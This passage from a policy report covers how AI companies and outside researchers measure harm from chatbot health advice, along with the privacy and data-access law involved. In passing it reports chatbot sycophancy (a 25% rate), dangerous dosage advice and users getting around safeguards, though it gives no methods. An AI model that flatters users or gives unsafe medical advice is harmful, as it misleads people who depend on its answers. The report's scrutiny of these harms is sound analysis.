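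Assessors can address this by keeping separate totals for minor, serious and fatal harm. A single score would require someone to decide how many £40 losses equal a haemorrhage. Assessors can also test any kind of question that could plausibly lead to a death, however rarely people ask it. OpenAI similarly runs special tests for suicidal conversations, which involve a tiny share of messages. Usage data should be able to raise a danger's priority, but a low count alone shouldn't remove a potentially fatal danger from the list.

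A bigger weakness is that the calculation ignores what people would have done without the assistant. If 150 people come to harm after using it, but 120 of them would have come to harm after using a search engine, the assistant has added 30 cases. If 200 would have come to harm with the search engine, the assistant has prevented 50. Bean and colleagues compared people using the models with people using their normal methods. Those using their normal methods were more likely to name a relevant condition, but both groups did about equally well at choosing the right level of care. Most people in both groups chose the wrong level, so blaming the assistant for every wrong choice would greatly overstate its effect.

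The UK trial shows the same danger. Between 6% and 8% of participants had clearly worse symptoms of anxiety or depression a few weeks after the conversation. Without a comparison group, this could look like evidence that AI advice damages mental health. But the rate was about the same among people who had only talked about their hobbies. (The trial found no lasting benefit to well-being from the personal advice either.)

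Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked. It suggests using Anthropic Interviewer, its tool for interviewing users, to contact people after they have received guidance. Sharma and colleagues also call for interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow people over several conversations. With users' consent, a company could link each conversation to a short survey, sent two weeks later, about what they had planned to do before the conversation, what they did and what happened.

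The company would need to choose participants for such a survey carefully. In the invented example, only 150 of 1,000,000 conversations lead to harm, so contacting 10,000 users at random would find one or two cases. If reviewers first identified seriously wrong answers and the company contacted 2,000 of the people who received them, about 600 would have acted on the answer and 30 of those would have been harmed. That would put the chance of harm among people who acted on a seriously wrong answer between roughly 3.5% and 7%, a much narrower range than threefold uncertainty.

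But a company that knows it has given someone dangerous dosage advice can't wait two weeks to see what happens. It would have to warn them at once, and the warning would prevent some of the harm the company was trying to measure. It could still ask, when it warned them, whether they had already followed the advice. People who became seriously ill might be the least likely to reply, so the company would probably underestimate the harm.

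Companies also choose which results to publish and how to express them. OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania can be accurately expressed as 0.01% of messages or as 560,000 people a week. A 65% improvement sounds reassuring when the starting rate is missing. The companies have published some unflattering figures, including the 25% sycophancy rate and the finding that users give higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. This is some evidence that they don't publish only good news, but readers can't know what they have kept back. For example, neither Anthropic's guidance study nor OpenAI's crisis disclosure gives a rate for wrong advice about medicine doses.

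A company could reduce this suspicion by announcing in advance which figures it will publish, how it defines them and when they will appear, and then publishing them whatever they show. Sharma and colleagues have released their prompts and rating scales, so others can apply the same measure to a different assistant. OpenAI warns that its future estimates may not be comparable with its past ones. When a company changes a classifier, it could run the old and new versions on the same sample and publish both results, so that readers can tell whether a fall in the reported number of people in crisis came from a change in users or a change in the definition.

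## Who may study the data, and what does the law allow?

Outsiders who don't trust the figures a company chooses to publish need a way to produce their own. In 2026, Anthropic let three research groups study Claude conversations through Anthropic Insights. From January 2027, European law will let approved researchers request some data about ChatGPT even if OpenAI doesn't want to share it. Apart from that law, researchers depend on a company's permission or on users who volunteer their conversations.

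### The terms of Anthropic's pilot

The pilot began in February 2026 with the Stanford and Oxford teams and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic chose groups with expertise it lacked, but also ones it already knew and trusted to cope with a rough first version. Other researchers can now express interest through a form, though the company hasn't decided how far to expand the programme.

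Each group wrote its own research questions, and Anthropic's staff helped turn them into facets. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the facets on about 250,000 conversations per group and paid for the runs. The groups received only cluster descriptions and counts, and had about 60 days to analyse them. Their contracts let Anthropic intervene on four grounds:

- users' privacy
- information that could help people break its rules
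- its own confidential information
- the accuracy of the research.

Otherwise, the groups may publish whatever they find, including results that embarrass Anthropic.

Anthropic edited or removed clusters covering 4.28% of the conversations in Stanford's open-ended results, 3.85% in Oxford's and 2.96% in METR's, and gave a short reason each time. It kept most clusters about misuse but withheld those that described how users had got around its safeguards. The Oxford figure excludes the facet that Anthropic withdrew completely because its wording was suspect.

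Withholding 3% or 4% of the data hardly affects a study of common subjects, but it could hide a rare danger. In the earlier invented example, one conversation in 10,000 was about doubling a dose of a blood thinner. The withheld 4% would be 400 times as large a share, so it could include all of those conversations.

The researchers chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions, but they relied on Anthropic for the measurements. Anthropic drew the samples, Claude labelled the conversations, and Anthropic's staff made the final decision on which results to share. This is most awkward when a study judges Claude's behaviour, because Claude assesses its own conversations and no outsider can check its labels. Anthropic has released the results it gave the researchers, so others can at least check the researchers' interpretations.

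The arrangement may also be hard to repeat on a larger scale. Anthropic found it slow and expensive to run, and only Stanford had finished its paper when Anthropic announced the first results in August.

### Other ways to get data

Anthropic believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Researchers at Duke and Harvard had worked on OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, but together with OpenAI's staff.

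| Route | Who chooses the questions | What outside researchers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Three invited groups | Cluster descriptions and counts |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | OpenAI staff and academic co-authors | Results of approved queries |
| OpenAI Signals | OpenAI | Published totals |
| Google's and Microsoft's reports | The company | Published totals |
| Opt-in panels | The researchers who run the panel | Conversations that volunteers share |

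Only opt-in panels let outside researchers compare a label with the conversation behind it. These panels also don't need a company's permission. The volunteers in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used their legal right to get a copy of their data from OpenAI. But volunteers may not be typical users, so a panel is better for testing a classifier than for estimating how many people ask about a disease. A panel of Claude users would also be better than WildChat for testing questions for Anthropic Insights, because its members would use Claude in more typical ways.

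### When European law treats data as anonymous

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person, and gives extra protection to health information. Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, so researchers can use and republish it freely. But if a cluster turned out to be personal data, a European university would need a legal basis to download it.

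The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, proposed three tests for anonymity in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026):

- **No record isolation:** the data contains no combination of details that belongs to only one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

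Data that passes all three is anonymous, but data that fails any of them needs further analysis, because a unique record may still not identify anyone. The guidelines are a draft update to a 2014 opinion, and the public consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission has separately proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus.

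The school bus driver's conversation fails the first test because nobody else in the data will have her combination of job, transplants and bakery. Clusters contain no individual records, so the third test matters most for them. A table could fail it if subtracting one figure from another revealed a fact about one person, as with the single conversation about addiction in Ashby described earlier. In the EDPB's example, two salary totals reveal what one engineer earns.

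An inference counts as meaningful only if it depends on the person's own data. "Green is a popular colour" doesn't become personal data just because someone guesses from it that Connor likes green. According to the EDPB, one way to check is to remove the person's record and see whether the conclusion still follows. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, so it suits this test well if epsilon is small and the guarantee covers everything the person contributed.

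The chance of identifying someone doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice for everyone in the data. That chance depends partly on who can get the data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a table of patients under tight security, so it can disregard the patients' relatives, who are very unlikely to see the table. Anthropic couldn't use this argument for the clusters it released, because any relative can download them. A contract with the three research groups wouldn't be enough either, since the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban on re-identification as equivalent to a legal one.

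The draft is also relevant to the dispute about planted conversations, in which Anthropic argues that the attack takes far more effort than it is worth. Disproportionate effort is a valid argument under the draft, but the EDPB warns against assuming that attackers lack motivation. A low success rate isn't a complete defence, because a technique can count as effective under the draft even if it works on only one person, provided the attacker can tell that it worked. In the tests by Annamalai and colleagues, the attacker usually could tell. Anthropic's case therefore depends mainly on how hard the attack would be against the real system, which nobody has publicly tested.

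The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends a "motivated intruder" test. The test is whether a reasonably competent person with no prior knowledge could identify someone through public sources and ordinary investigation, without skilled hacking or breaking the law. Anthropic's version is stricter in one respect, because its intruder can use the most capable AI models. The EDPB considers a broader range of people who might identify someone, including neighbours, rogue employees, cybercriminals and intelligence agencies.

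### Permission to make the data anonymous

The GDPR applies while a company is producing anonymous results, even if the results themselves identify no one. Software that reads Maria Kowalski's question and adds it to a count is processing information about her father's health. The company needs a general legal basis for this and, because the information concerns health, must also qualify for one of a shorter list of exemptions.

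An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* listed research among the company's "legitimate interests". Legitimate interests are a valid general basis but not one of the exemptions for health data, so a company that relies on them also needs an exemption, such as explicit consent or scientific research. The EDPB presumes that the grounds for the original processing also cover anonymisation if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purposes. Answering a question about warfarin and studying how people use chatbots are arguably different purposes.

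The research exemption may be easier for a university to use than for a company studying its own product. The EDPB adopted separate draft guidelines on scientific research in April 2026. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the consultation ran until 25 June.

### The gaps in US health privacy law

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, protects information based on who holds it. It covers organisations such as healthcare providers and insurers, according to Andrew Crawford, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology quoted in Cloudwards' *ChatGPT Health’s Launches Amid Privacy, Security and Accuracy Concerns*. The US has no general privacy law to protect the same information when other organisations hold it.

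A medical record can lose HIPAA's protection when a patient copies it from a hospital's website into a chatbot. OpenAI explains in *Health in ChatGPT*, its help page for the feature that connects medical records to ChatGPT, that it doesn't offer the contract HIPAA requires between a hospital and a supplier handling its patients' data. OpenAI has separate products for hospitals and clinicians that support HIPAA compliance. HIPAA may apply when a nurse uses one of those to ask about a patient's blood thinner, but it generally doesn't when a patient asks the same question through a personal account.

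Some states have filled part of this gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act and a similar law in Nevada have applied to most companies since March 2024. Both require companies to get consent before collecting or sharing "consumer health data", unless they need it to provide a service the person has asked for. People in Washington can sue over violations, while Nevada leaves enforcement to its attorney general. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) says that some information people give to Health in ChatGPT may fall under these laws. Questions typed into an ordinary chat could too, because the definitions depend on what the information reveals about a person's health.

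The Washington law doesn't cover properly de-identified data, and it exempts some public-interest research supervised by an independent ethics board. A company could therefore publish totals about residents' health questions, but it has a reason to involve such a board if it wants researchers to work with more detailed data.

### What users have agreed to

Companies tell users about aggregate research, usually in a sentence or two of a long policy. OpenAI says in its *US privacy policy* (2026) that it aggregates or de-identifies personal data to analyse how people use its services and to conduct research, and that it may share the results with third parties. Its *EU privacy policy* contains almost the same clause on research. Anthropic describes its clustering tool on a help page, where it says it may share the results with the public.

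Both companies let users opt out of having their conversations used to train models, but neither describes a way to opt out of this research specifically. For METR's study of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Anthropic sampled only people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. It mentions no such condition for the Claude.ai conversations that Stanford and Oxford studied. People who have turned off training may therefore reasonably but wrongly believe that nobody analyses their questions.

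Europeans can object to processing that relies on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. They have to object before the results are published, because nobody can take one person's conversation out of a published count. Under the EDPB's draft, a company would also have to tell people clearly that it will turn their personal data into anonymous data, which the GDPR no longer covers.

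Letting people opt out of research would respect their wishes, but it would make the figures less accurate if people with sensitive questions opted out more often. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing how many people had opted out. They could also ask for active consent when a study needs more than totals. Anthropic collects answers from people who take part in its interviews and surveys. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that the company may combine those answers with other data from the person's account for aggregated analysis. People who agree to an interview might not expect this.

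### Health in ChatGPT

OpenAI's promises about health conversations changed during 2026. In January, OpenAI described a separate, isolated space for these conversations in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* and promised not to train its main models on conversations there. In July, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a version that lets people in the US connect their medical records and Apple Health data, which ChatGPT can then use in any conversation. Chats from the old space remain in a separate project.

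In early November, OpenAI still promised on its help page that it would not train on connected records or on conversations that used them, whatever a person's settings. Its privacy notice of 19 November limits this promise to the records themselves. OpenAI may now train on conversations that refer to those records, unless the user has turned training off. For example, if ChatGPT quotes a blood test result in its answer, OpenAI may train on that answer, though not on the original record.

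None of these promises rules out aggregate research, but they can affect usage figures, because OpenAI Signals leaves out people who have opted out of training. Suppose 6 of every 100 conversations concern health, and a study excludes two of those because they use connected records. The measured health share falls from 6% to 4.1% (4 of 98), though people are asking as many health questions as before. The missing conversations would probably include many from people with serious illnesses, who have the most to gain from connecting their records.

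The July version also makes health conversations harder to recognise. ChatGPT can use a connected record to suggest a restaurant for someone with an allergy. A classifier would probably label that conversation as food, but a bad suggestion could put the person in hospital.

### Courts and regulators

Courts can order a company to hand over conversations that outside researchers may not read. In copyright lawsuits by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order stopped covering new conversations in September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a more senior judge upheld that order in January 2026.

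That is 80 times as many conversations as each group in Anthropic's pilot studied, and the order covers their full text. If 5% of them concern health, the order covers about a million health conversations. The court restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it, but a story like the bus driver's stays in the text after names are removed. The lawyers wanted the logs as evidence about copyright, so the case may produce no findings about medical advice.

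Such orders can also delay the removal of deleted conversations. OpenAI normally removes them within 30 days, but its US policy allows it to keep them longer when the law requires it, for example after a subpoena. OpenAI also promises not to re-identify de-identified data "unless required by law".

Regulators can demand internal documents as well as conversations. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety from AI companies. Such documents could include error rates that a company has measured but not published. But the FTC generally keeps what it obtains in an investigation confidential, so the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case.

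### Europe's right of access for researchers

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under that law, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search feature. The deadline for compliance is the end of December, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026).

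OpenAI will have to assess risks, including those to public health and well-being, and pay for an independent audit every year. It will also have to answer data requests from vetted researchers who study those risks. A national regulator decides which researchers qualify, so OpenAI can't limit access to people it already knows, the way Anthropic did in its pilot. OpenAI can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or expose trade secrets.

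It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the right covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the designation is based on search, while many conversations involve no search. They think researchers could argue that the chat function is a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If that argument fails, a question about warfarin might be covered when ChatGPT searches the web for the answer but not when it answers directly. A study of dangerous advice would then miss the answers given without a search.

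### Should companies have to report or give access?

The argument for requiring companies by law to share data is that they otherwise control both the evidence and who examines it. A company can end a voluntary programme after an embarrassing result, and a company that never starts one can't be compared with its rivals. A legal duty could also make companies use the same definitions. At present, nobody can tell which of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gives dangerous advice about medicines most often, because the companies don't publish comparable counts.

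Privacy is the most serious objection. Every new group that sees detailed data could leak it, and each additional set of results makes it easier to work out facts about individuals. A duty to support long-term studies could make companies keep conversations they would otherwise delete, and courts could then demand them. If people learned that outsiders might read their questions, some would stop asking about addiction, abuse or debt, even when an assistant could have helped them.

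Cost is a weaker objection to researcher access for the largest companies than for small ones. Anthropic's experience shows that providing access carefully takes a lot of staff time, which a company with few users may not be able to afford. The Digital Services Act deals with this by applying its strictest rules only to services above a certain size, but a small service for cancer patients could be riskier than a large one used mostly for homework.

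Many of these objections apply less to compulsory reporting than to compulsory access. A regulator could require each large provider to publish a few counts every year, such as how many users asked whether to change a dose of medicine. Providers would all use the same definition for each count. If they also counted each person only once and added noise, the totals would reveal almost nothing about any individual. The regulator would also have to check each company's classifier against human labels.

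Such counts wouldn't show whether the answers were safe. Someone outside the company has to read real conversations to judge that, and it is least intrusive to start with users who have agreed to it. A law could require large providers to ask a random sample of users for permission and let vetted clinicians read what those users share. The company would have to report how many people refused, but the clinicians still wouldn't know what those people had asked.
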